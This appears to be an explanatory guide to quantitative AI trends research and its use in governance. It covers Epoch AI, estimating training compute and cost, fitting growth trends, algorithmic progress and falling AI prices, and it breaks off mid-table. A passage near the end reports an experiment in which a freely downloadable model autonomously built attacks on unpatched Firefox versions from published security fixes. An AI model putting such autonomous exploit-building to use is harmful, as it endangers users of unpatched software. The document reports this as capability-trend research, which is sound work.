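# Quantitative AI Trends Research as a Route into Governance Work

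## What AI trends researchers do and who employs them

AI trends researchers use data to estimate how the inputs, costs, capabilities and economic effects of artificial intelligence change over time. They measure quantities such as the number of chips in a data centre, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and the share of workers who use a chatbot on most days. They then calculate growth rates and, more cautiously, project the trends forward.

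AI companies often disclose little about how they build their systems, but some laws now depend on those details. An official who wants to know how many models a rule will cover usually has to rely on an outside estimate. Trends researchers produce such estimates, which makes their work useful for AI governance, the laws, standards and institutions through which societies try to steer the technology. The best-known organisation in trends research is Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute based in San Francisco.

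### The main quantities

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to produce a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Large models need so many that researchers work in powers of ten and call each factor of ten an order of magnitude. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models (those among the most capable or most heavily trained of their time) has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months.

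Cost has grown more slowly, by about 3.5 times a year, because a dollar buys more computing each year. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the fivefold growth in compute. The figures cover different periods, so this is only a rough check.

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same performance with less compute. Researchers can't measure it directly, so they infer it by comparing older and newer models that perform equally well. It also complicates their other estimates. Epoch AI's staff guessed the undisclosed training compute of several models from their test scores, but not that of Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro. It was newer than the rest and had probably needed less compute to reach its scores, so the method would have given too high a number.

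Capability is what a model can do, and researchers usually measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks become less useful as models approach full marks, so researchers also use capability indexes, which combine many benchmark results into one score and allow comparisons between models tested on different benchmarks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* in November 2026, beating the previous record of 169. The record has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so this one release added roughly four months of progress at that pace.

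The use of AI in the economy is the least settled of these subjects. It covers who uses AI, for which tasks, and how that affects output, wages and jobs. Researchers draw on polls, company accounts and usage data (records of what people do with AI products). AI companies hold most of the usage data, so outsiders have to find substitutes. Epoch AI has built a database from the ChatGPT histories of 5,000 Americans on a survey panel, running from December 2022 to December 2025. It is a good substitute, though people who share their chat histories may differ from those who would refuse.

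### From a model's details to a legal count

The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of compute pose "systemic risk", and it puts extra duties on their developers. Epoch AI's staff estimated that Meta trained its language model Llama 3.1 405B with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. They based the estimate on the public figures for the model's number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it) and the size of its training dataset, labelled it "high-precision" and entered it in their database. They then searched for every publicly disclosed model above the EU's compute threshold. The resulting list, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 models, including Llama 3.1 405B.

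The count of 33 is uncertain. Only nine of the models are labelled "high-precision", while fourteen are "low-precision" and ten are "speculative". Epoch AI also named 22 further models that it believed were under the threshold but could not confidently rule out. Llama would stay on the list even if the true figure were only a third of the estimate, or about 1.3 × 10^25. Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, would drop off if its true figure were a tenth lower than the estimate of 1.1 × 10^25, which is based on a reported training cost and a cloud provider's prices. The total also depends on the staff's decision to count all variants of Llama 3.1 405B as one model.

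Maintaining such a list takes a lot of routine work. Epoch AI's database holds more than 3,500 models, the oldest from 1950. An automated search looks for new releases every week, staff add others by hand, and major models should appear within two weeks of release. Each record includes notes on how the number was estimated and a grade for its accuracy. "Confident" means accurate within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 30. A "Speculative" estimate therefore covers a range of almost three orders of magnitude, which is too wide to settle most questions about a threshold.

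### Epoch AI as an employer

Epoch AI grew out of this database. According to its *Making sense of AI*, volunteers began collecting data on machine-learning models in 2021 and founded the organisation in 2022, after the success of their paper on training compute that year. Epoch AI has since added databases on chips, data centres, company finances and AI use, and it builds and runs benchmarks. Its researchers use satellite images and building permits to gather information on data centres.

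Epoch AI was still a small organisation in 2025, with 21 full-time staff (Epoch AI, 2026). It spent about $5 million, raised $10.3 million and reported 13 commissioned research projects and consultations. Its staff published mostly short pieces that year, with 38 short data analyses and 40 newsletter issues but only 14 reports and papers, 30% fewer than in 2024.

Not everyone at Epoch AI is a researcher. Its staff page, *We’re a team of scientists investigating the future of AI*, listed 22 people in March 2026. Ten had research or research-engineering posts, counting the head of data. The others were the executive director, five software and web developers, four operations staff, a designer and a communications manager. According to a mid-2026 job advertisement, Epoch AI's *Head of People*, the organization planned to grow from around 30 people to around 70 within six to eight months.

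Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic organisation formerly named Open Philanthropy, pays for most of this work. In October 2026 it gave Epoch AI $22.7 million, about four and a half times what Epoch spent in 2025. Epoch's *Funders* page lists gifts of $70,000 or more, and those from Coefficient Giving since June 2022 add up to roughly $47.8 million, about 96% of the donations listed with an amount. Epoch also earns money from paid commissions, but losing Coefficient Giving's support would still be serious for the institute and for anyone planning a career there.

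Epoch AI lists among its clients the EU AI Office, which oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and two British government bodies, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It also lists the AI companies OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, the investors Sequoia and Bridgewater, and an electricity research institute. Epoch publicly discloses that it invests part of its own funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, within a diversified portfolio.

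Some of these ties have caused trouble. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and for a time was the only AI company with access. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), the director, Jaime Sevilla, conceded that this had lowered confidence in the scores of OpenAI's own models. He also said it was a mistake to tell contributing mathematicians about OpenAI's funding only if they asked. Epoch has since promised to disclose funders to all contributors, keep ownership of future benchmarks and give companies equal access.

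### Other employers

Sevilla wrote in the same statement that he knew of no other organisation in quite the same niche. Elsewhere in the field, trends work is usually one part of a larger job.

The main university project is the AI Index, a yearly compilation from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) has nine chapters, on topics from research and development to medicine, education and public opinion, so its staff cover much more than compute and benchmarks. Its section on notable models uses Epoch's dataset, so Epoch's model counts don't independently confirm the report's.

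Governments employ some researchers directly and hire others by the project. The Joint Research Centre (2025), the European Commission's science service, ran a pool of outside experts from September 2024 to June 2025 to help the AI Office decide which models count as general-purpose and which pose systemic risk. The resulting series of studies includes *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), which Sevilla wrote with three others. In Britain, the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, publishes its own trends report.

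Policy institutes do similar work when a policy question requires it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. The upper figure is about three times the lower one, and a range this wide is typical of such forecasts.

Organizations that mainly evaluate models need trend data to interpret their results. METR, a nonprofit, is known for measuring models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In 2025 METR funded a collaboration with Epoch AI on a benchmark of long software projects.

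Forecasting groups use this research as an input to their own models. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which models how soon and how fast AI might advance, told Epoch AI that his team had used Epoch's capability index to estimate the recent rate of software progress, a parameter in their model. Any error in the index therefore carries over into the forecast. Coefficient Giving, Epoch's largest funder, regularly uses Epoch's reports in much the same way for its own estimates of AI timelines, which inform its grants.

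AI companies employ people with the same skills, and they have data that outsiders can't see. Google DeepMind worked with Epoch AI on a method for comparing models tested on different benchmarks. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at DeepMind, said in a comment published by Epoch that the company was applying the method to its internal models and trying to extend it to forecast dangerous capabilities. Some companies also have economics teams that study how customers use their products.

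### How the work differs from advocacy and safety testing

Epoch AI does not lobby or make policy recommendations. Its staff may give personal opinions, but the institute takes no position on AI policy or on whether AI progress is good. It does describe what a policy would lead to, and such descriptions can come close to recommendations. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. It concluded that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. It did not recommend either option, but a reader who already thinks regulators are overstretched may well take this as a recommendation.

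This restraint seems to have won Epoch AI some trust. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI told Epoch that federal policy circles in Washington do not see it as having "motivated reasoning". Epoch chose to publish that remark among other favourable ones, so it is weak evidence of what Epoch's critics think. The rule does not restrict what Epoch's people do after they leave. One co-founder left to start an AI safety organisation, and another left to start a company that aims to automate work.

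Safety testers check whether a particular model can do serious harm or get around its safeguards, often before the public can use it, and their findings may affect its release. Trends researchers want to measure many models in the same way over several years and publish the results. These aims can conflict. In 2025, when Epoch AI was considering whether to evaluate models before release, Sevilla worried that non-disclosure agreements would stop it from sharing what it learned. Government testers have legal powers that an institute like Epoch lacks. From 2 August 2026 the European Commission could demand access to frontier models, and its evaluation unit had 36 staff for the task, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

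The two kinds of work have since become more similar. In November 2026 Bogaart and colleagues described an experiment in which Epoch's researchers gave GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, the published security fixes for the Firefox browser. In an offline test environment and without human input, the model used the fixes to build attacks on six recent versions whose users had not yet received them, at about $1,000 each. It failed to do the same with Chrome. A safety tester could have run the same experiment, but Epoch's researchers presented it as evidence of a trend, the spread of advanced hacking ability to freely available models. They expect such attacks to increase as those models improve.

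## Estimating the compute and cost of a training run

Analysts have two standard ways to estimate training compute. The parameter-based method uses the model's size and the amount of training data, and the hardware-based method uses the chips and how long they ran. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is a good model to practise on because Meta published the inputs for both methods, which is unusual for a model of its size.

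### From parameters and tokens

The parameter-based formula is

C = 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) that the model processes in training. If the developer goes through the same data twice, every token counts twice.

The six is the number of operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, the computer multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations. In the backward pass, it works out how to change the parameters to reduce the error. This takes about twice as many operations, or four, because the computer has to calculate both how each parameter affected the error and what signal to send back to the previous layer.

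Meta's technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, so

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP.

Meta's own figure is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta probably used the same formula, so the match shows that the inputs are right but doesn't test the method.

Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, meaning it uses every parameter to process every token. Many other models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a small routing network sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. The other subnetworks' parameters aren't used for that token, so N should include only the active parameters. For a hypothetical model with 600 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, and 15 trillion training tokens, the correct estimate is 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. An analyst who used all 600 billion would get 5.4 × 10^25, which is fifteen times the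 correct figure and would wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold.

The formula leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others in the same text. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its model database, lists the operations for each type of layer. Its list puts attention in training at roughly 12 × layers × width × text length operations per token, where width is how many numbers represent a token inside the model. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, and Meta trained it mostly on texts of 8,192 tokens. Attention therefore adds about 2.0 × 10^11 operations per token to the formula's 2.43 × 10^12, or 8%. NVIDIA, which makes the chips, uses a figure for this model that is 9% above the formula's. A fuller calculation by Erben and colleagues, which included the roughly 5% of training done on very long texts, gave a total of 4.06 × 10^25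 operations.

The error is larger for small models, because attention compute shrinks less than the parameter count does. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses the simple formula and gives 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 15 trillion tokens. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), a paper on training families of models, gives 9.46 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama 3 8B, which is 31% more. Attention accounts for most of that difference. The difference matters little when judging whether a model is near a legal threshold, but it could distort a close comparison between two small models.

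### From chips and hours

The hardware-based formula is

C = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation.

Peak speed is the maximum number of operations per second listed in the chip's specifications. Utilisation is the share of this maximum the chips achieve in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs.

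The chip-hours for Llama are in Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, a model card that covers all three sizes of the model despite its title. The 405B version took 30.84 million hours on NVIDIA's H100. NVIDIA puts the H100's peak at 989 trillion operations per second in BF16, the 16-bit number format that Meta used. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports utilisation of 38–43%, depending on the stage of training. At 40%,

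(3.084 × 10^7) × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 = 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

Two easy mistakes would inflate the estimate. One is to use the card's total of 39.3 million hours, which covers all three models and would raise the answer to 5.6 × 10^25. The other is to use the H100's peak in an 8-bit format, which is twice as high and would double the estimate.

The hardware estimate is 16% higher than the parameter estimate. Lost time probably explains part of the gap. Meta's utilisation figures describe the chips while they were training, but over one 54-day period the job stopped 466 times, mostly because of faulty hardware. Meta reported only that useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time. If the 30.84 million hours include the stoppages, the hardware estimate falls to between 3.95 and 4.4 × 10^25. Including attention in the parameter estimate raises it to 4.06 × 10^25, which is within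 that range. Some of the gap may also come from later fine-tuning, because Meta didn't say whether the hours include it.

The chip-hours also imply a plausible length for the run. Meta used up to 16,384 chips, which provide about 393,000 chip-hours a day, so the run needed at least 78 days.

Epoch AI prefers to count operations from parameters and tokens when it can, because outsiders usually have to guess utilisation. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulators. A developer has logs of its chip use, and sharing them reveals less than disclosing the model's design and dataset size. Both preferences make sense, since a regulator can ask for data that Epoch can't get.

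### When a company discloses nothing

For most leading models, analysts have neither set of inputs. They use second-hand reports, remarks by executives and test scores instead.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, based on reports about the hardware and the length of the run. Solving the hardware formula for training time is a quick way to check whether this figure is plausible. Erben and colleagues cite a report of about 25,000 A100s, an older NVIDIA chip with a peak of 312 trillion operations per second. At 35% utilisation, these chips would need 89 days. This is consistent with the two to four months that large training runs usually take, but the numbers may all come from the same leak, which would make their agreement weak evidence.

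Training cost can also be used to estimate compute. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, which Epoch AI converted into a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. For the larger Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI estimated 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP based on the likely compute of Anthropic's smaller models and of rival models from the same period, and labelled the figure speculative.

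When only a model's benchmark scores are available, analysts can estimate its training compute from them. For each benchmark, they fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known. They then find the compute at which each curve matches the unknown model's score and take the median. Epoch AI tested the method by hiding known compute values and estimating them from scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about a third too low, and the estimate for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 was more than four times the true value.

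This method doesn't work for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which do extra computation while answering. Their scores reflect inference as well as training, so the curves would overestimate their training compute. Epoch AI also warns users not to include these estimates in studies of how compute affects benchmark scores, because the estimates come from those scores.

Epoch's accuracy labels are meant as 90% confidence intervals. An estimate can still be labelled "Confident" if utilisation is the only guessed input, because utilisation usually falls within a narrow range. For MedBERT, a medical language model, the developers reported the chip and training time but not the number format. The format could change the estimate fourfold, so an estimate like this may drop to "Likely". Epoch labels its GPT-4 estimate "Speculative".

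An analyst can also build a range from the uncertainty in each input. Suppose the number of chips is known within a factor of 1.2, the duration within 1.5 and the utilisation within 1.3. If all three were wrong in the same direction, the estimate could be off by a factor of 2.3. Independent errors partly cancel, so the analyst squares the logarithm of each factor, adds the squares, takes the square root of the sum and converts back from the logarithm, which gives a factor of about 1.7. If all the inputs come from one source, their errors may not be independent, and the wider range, a factor of 2.3, is safer.

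### What counts as training compute

These methods were designed for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Developers now do much more than pre-training, so analysts have to decide which computation to count. Erben and colleagues propose counting all computation that directly contributes to changes in the final model's parameters. This rule is reasonable, but in some cases it is unclear what counts, and in others the computation is hard to measure.

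Reinforcement learning makes training compute harder to measure. The model attempts tasks, a scoring system rates the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Generating a token takes about 2N operations and training on it takes 6N, so the total is 8N per token if the developer trains on every token. If the developer keeps only one token in ten, each kept token takes 20N to generate and 6N to train on, or 26N in total. That is more than four times the standard 6N, and companies rarely publish what share of tokens they keep. Epoch AI also records fine-tuning compute separately from its main training figure, so anyone who uses only the main figure may miss the compute spent on reinforcement learning.

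Some kinds of post-training, the further training that follows pre-training, add very little to a model's total compute. The developers of Tülu 405B, a version of Llama, trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. This step also requires running a fixed copy of the model for comparison, which brings the compute to 8N FLOP per token. According to Erben and colleagues, the step used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP for 150 million tokens, roughly 1/80,000 of Llama's pre-training compute. They note that such small steps can still improve particular abilities a good deal, which is a weakness of compute as a measure of risk.

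Synthetic data is training material written by another model. Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate it, because developers can reuse the data for other models and an auditor would struggle to tell which model wrote which data. But a recital of the EU's AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that should count, so the law may require including it.

In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The compute estimate for the small model depends heavily on how much of the teacher's work the analyst includes. For Google's Gemma 3 12B, *Scaling with Collapse* gives 1.34 × 10^24 FLOP for the small model alone, 2.46 × 10^24 with the teacher's forward passes, and 5.80 × 10^24 with the teacher's training as well. Under the rule proposed by Erben and colleagues, the middle figure is correct because the teacher did not change during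 distillation.

Erben and colleagues exclude discarded runs, which are experiments that developers abandon or use only to plan the final run. Meta's planning experiments for Llama used at most 10^22 FLOP each, so even a hundred of the largest would have added less than 3% to the final run's compute. A large run that fails halfway could add far more, but companies have little reason to announce such a failure.

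### From compute to cost

The simplest cost estimate multiplies chip-hours by a rental price. At an assumed $2 an hour, Llama 3.1 405B would have cost $62 million. DeepSeek used this method for its widely quoted V3 figure, which covers only the final run.

Meta owns its chips, though, and used them for other work afterwards. A fairer estimate of what the run cost Meta would spread the purchase price over the chips' useful life and charge the run for its share. Assume that each H100 cost $40,000, including its part of the server. Epoch AI adds 23% for the network that connects the cluster, which gives $49,200. Spread evenly over four years, that is $1.40 an hour, or $43 million for the run. (Epoch's own method is more elaborate and uses a depreciated hardware price.)

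To estimate electricity use, Epoch AI multiplies the chip's 700 watts by 1.82 to include the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other overheads. That makes 1,376 watts per chip and about 42 million kilowatt-hours for the run. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs $3.4 million.

Staff cost much more than electricity. In a study of development costs, Epoch AI found that staff accounted for 29–49% of the total, hardware for 47–67% and energy for 2–6%. If staff made up the same share of Meta's costs, the total would be $66–92 million, excluding chip time for experiments.

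| What the figure covers | Calculation | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips for the final run | 30.84 million hours × $2 | $62 million |
| Share of the chips' purchase cost | 30.84 million hours × $1.40 | $43 million |
| The same, plus electricity | $43 million + $3.4 million | $47 million |
| The same, plus staff | Staff at 29–49% of the total | $66–92 million |
| Buying the whole cluster | 16,384 chips × $49,200 | $806 million |

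Any of these figures could appear in a headline as "the cost of Llama", although the highest is almost nineteen times the lowest. The rental figure helps estimate what it would cost someone else to repeat the run. The purchase price is more useful for judging who could attempt it without renting.

### Fitting a growth trend

Training compute grows by multiplication, so analysts fit a straight line to its logarithm:

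log10(C) = a + b × t

where t is time in years. The slope b is the number of orders of magnitude added per year, and 10^b is the yearly growth factor. A slope of 0.7 means 10^0.7, or about fivefold growth. The doubling time is 0.301 divided by the slope, which here is 0.43 years, or 5.2 months.

The table shows five large models with compute estimates from Epoch AI.

| Model | Months after GPT-4 | Training compute (FLOP) | log10 |
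|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 25.32 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 9 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 25.70 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 25.58 |
| GPT-4.5 | 23 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 25.81 |
| Grok-3 | 23 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 26.66 |

To get the slope, we subtract the average date from each date and the average logarithm from each logarithm. We then multiply the two differences for each model, add up the products, and divide by the sum of the squared date differences. The slope is 0.0377 per month, or 0.45 per year, so compute grew about 2.8 times a year in this sample.

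Five models are far too few for a reliable growth rate, as a bootstrap shows. The analyst draws five models at random from the list, allowing repeats, and fits the line again. A draw with Grok-3 twice and no GPT-4.5 gives growth of 4.8 times a year, while a draw with GPT-4.5 twice and no Grok-3 gives 1.7. The analyst repeats this several thousand times and reports the range that contains the middle 90% of the results. The analyst can also vary each model's compute within its margin of error on every draw, so that the range includes uncertainty in the compute estimates.

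A bootstrap can't correct a poor choice of models. Leaving out GPT-4.5 altogether raises the rate to 4.0. There is a case for doing so, since its compute was only a seventh of that of Grok-3, released the same month, and was estimated from benchmark scores. But an analyst who makes such choices after seeing the results can get almost any rate, so it is better to fix a rule beforehand. Epoch AI defines frontier models as those in the top ten by training compute when they came out, so the threshold rises over time. A fixed minimum such as 10^23 FLOP would exclude the smaller models of early years and keep any later model that exceeds it, which tends to make growth look slower.

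Real samples also show the effect, though more mildly. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts growth in training compute at 4.4 times a year for all notable models since 2010 and 5 times a year for frontier language models since 2020. Over five years, the first rate multiplies compute by about 1,650 and the second by 3,125.

Growth rates are less sensitive than totals to some errors. If every estimate is half the true value, the calculated growth rate is still correct. But an error that grows over time will distort it. For example, analysts who leave out the compute used for reinforcement learning in recent models will underestimate growth.

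### Current growth rates

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models grows fivefold each year, with a 90% interval of four to six times. Over three years, that interval compounds to growth of 64 to 216 times.

The estimate may not describe the most recent models well. In 2026, Epoch AI's summary of its findings still listed xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Fivefold annual growth from there would have passed 4 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026. Grok 4 may have been ahead of the trend, growth may have slowed, or companies may have trained larger models without publishing enough for an estimate, and the known training runs don't show which.

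There are also reasons to expect growth in training compute to slow. Epoch AI found that training time for frontier language models has grown by 1.4 times a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months probably don't make economic sense. On the current trend, developers will reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If training time stopped growing and nothing else changed, compute growth would fall from five times a year to about 3.6. Developers could make up the difference with more chips, but Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5 times a year, so a single frontier run would take a larger share of new capacity every year.

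Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5 times a year. In an older paper, *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found growth of 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. At least part of the difference comes from the choice of models. Epoch AI's list of training costs with the same 2.4 rate goes back to small models such as Xception, an image classifier from 2016 that cost about $10,000 to train. The newer figure is the better guide to the cost of the next large language model, but over five years it gives a result more than six times as high as the older one.

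Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing fourfold a year, while OpenAI's is growing threefold. These totals include the cost of experiments and of serving customers, so dividing them by the number of models released would greatly overstate the cost of a training run.

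## Measuring algorithmic progress, prices and capabilities

To measure algorithmic progress, analysts collect data on models' compute, training data, release dates and test performance. They fit an equation that predicts performance from the other three, then use it to work out how much less compute a model needs to reach the same performance after a year of improvements in methods.

The simplest version leaves out data:

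P = a + b × log10(C) + c × t

In the equation P = a + b log10(C) + ct, P is performance, C is training compute, t is the release date in years, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Suppose b is 10 points for each order of magnitude of compute and c is 4.5 points a year. A year of better methods then raises performance as much as increasing compute by 0.45 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 2.8 (10^0.45). A developer could therefore match last year's performance with about 2.8 times less compute.

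### The 2024 estimate and its revisions

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used a fuller version of this method in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They extended scaling laws, which are equations that predict a model's error from its size and amount of training data, to include improvement over time. They used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This is the example's rate of 2.8 times a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. Growth in compute still contributed more to the models' improvement than better methods did.

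Later work has lowered the estimate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites Whitfill's argument that the models with the most compute also tend to be the most efficient, which makes the effects of compute and efficiency hard to separate. Correcting for this might cut the total gain by about a factor of ten.

Gundlach and colleagues also tried to reproduce the gains by experiment. They trained small models, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but the improvements together produced only 7.9. Even after including other papers' estimates for better data, tokenisers and mixture-of-experts designs, they got a factor of less than 100, compared with Ho and colleagues' figure of about 22,000 for the whole period.

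Most of the gap seems to come from scale. The largest improvement was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the experiments, a Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach modest performance and 29 times less to reach a higher level. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model's compute in 2023. At that scale, the switch reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better split of compute between parameters and data contributes a further factor of 3.7, and the remaining changes contribute a factor of 2.6. Together, these multiply to about 3,360, or 2.1 times a year.

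This is a long extrapolation, because the largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters. The result is also sensitive to how quickly LSTMs improve with compute, which few people have studied, and the extrapolation leaves a factor of 6.5 between the two totals unexplained. The evidence that gains depend on scale is stronger than the evidence for any particular total.

Because of scale, the measured growth rate also depends on which older method is used for comparison. In a hypothetical series of ever-larger Transformers that all use the same mixture-of-experts design, efficiency relative to LSTMs grows 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage widens as compute rises. The same models are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so by that comparison the growth rate is zero. Anyone who quotes a rate of algorithmic progress should therefore name the older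 method. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, limits on compute would slow algorithmic progress too, and small developers have gained much less from it than large ones.

The choice of rate matters when, for example, an official asks how much compute a developer would need to match GPT-4 three years after its release. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. At 2.8 times a year, the answer is about 9 × 10^23, with a range of 1.4 × 10^23 to 3.5 × 10^24 based on Ho and colleagues' interval. At 2.1 times a year, it is 2.3 × 10^24. All these answers assume that a trend from 2012 to 2023 continued afterwards. They also leave out reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to such models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though at a much higher cost per answer.

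### The price of a fixed level of performance

Outsiders can study prices more directly, because companies publish what they charge per token. The cost of answering a question is that price multiplied by the number of tokens the model uses to answer it. An analyst finds the cheapest model that reaches a chosen benchmark score, then repeats the search at later dates to see how the price has changed.

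*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, tracks the price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering maths, science and games of skill. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, which leaves about 8% of the original price after a year (0.53^4), roughly a thirteenfold fall.

Roodman and Bye's best-known example is the price of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. In January 2025 this cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 725-fold fall. That is roughly 80-fold a year, about six times the average rate. (They name the first model as o3, but Epoch AI dates o3 to April 2025, so they may mean the smaller o3-mini.) Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given level, by about 75-fold a year, and two years later they fall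 by 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest this is because companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up.

Prices fell by a factor of 16 to 19 a year on maths benchmarks but only 7 to 10 on games. Roodman and Bye don't explain the difference. One likely cause is that models reached the games scores longer ago, and the price of reaching a score falls more slowly as time passes. Another is that developers have worked much harder on maths than on chess puzzles, so small, cheap models probably caught up sooner on maths.

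The subject can't fully explain the differences. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of price declines of 24.5 times a year on MATH 500 and 3.23 times on AIME 2024, which are both maths tests. The target score also matters, because the measured price drops to a new small model's price if that model just reaches the target, but stays the same if it misses by a point. An earlier study found declines of between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the target.

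*The Price of Progress* found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18. A customer who always buys the newest model may therefore pay more over time.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, got a much lower figure by estimating how list prices per token changed across the whole market, after adjusting for capability, rather than following the cheapest model at each capability level. From January 2025 to July 2026, these adjusted prices fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 59%. Individual models' prices barely moved, and almost all of the decline came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price.

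Zhu found no clear decline in the price of a completed task. This doesn't refute Epoch AI's result, because Zhu's token counts come from one measurement in mid-2026 and the data include only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's list of the cheapest at each level. Both studies also face an objection from Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, who pointed out that AI companies make large losses, so investor subsidies may explain some of the fall in prices.

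A task that costs $1 today would cost 0.6 cents in two years at the thirteenfold rate, or 4.5 cents at the slower, 4.7-fold rate for older performance levels. The slower rate is the better guide for a task that models have been able to do for some time.

### Combining benchmarks into one scale

Tracking a fixed score works only while the benchmark can still distinguish between models, and Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Models from different years often have no benchmark in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch AI, addresses this by using models scored on several benchmarks to link those benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the method to 41 benchmarks.

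Zhu built a similar scale with a formula from educational testing, and Epoch AI's published curves have the same S-shape:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − d)))

θ is the model's ability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Rearranging the formula gives

a × (θ − d) = ln(score / (1 − score)).

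The right-hand side is the log-odds of the score. It is 0 at 50%, about 1 at 73%, about 2 at 88%, about −1 at 27% and about −2 at 12%.

Suppose we have scores for three models on an easy benchmark and a hard one, but only model B was tested on both. To simplify the arithmetic, let a be 1 for each benchmark and set the easy one's difficulty to 0.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Ability |
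|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | no score | 0 |
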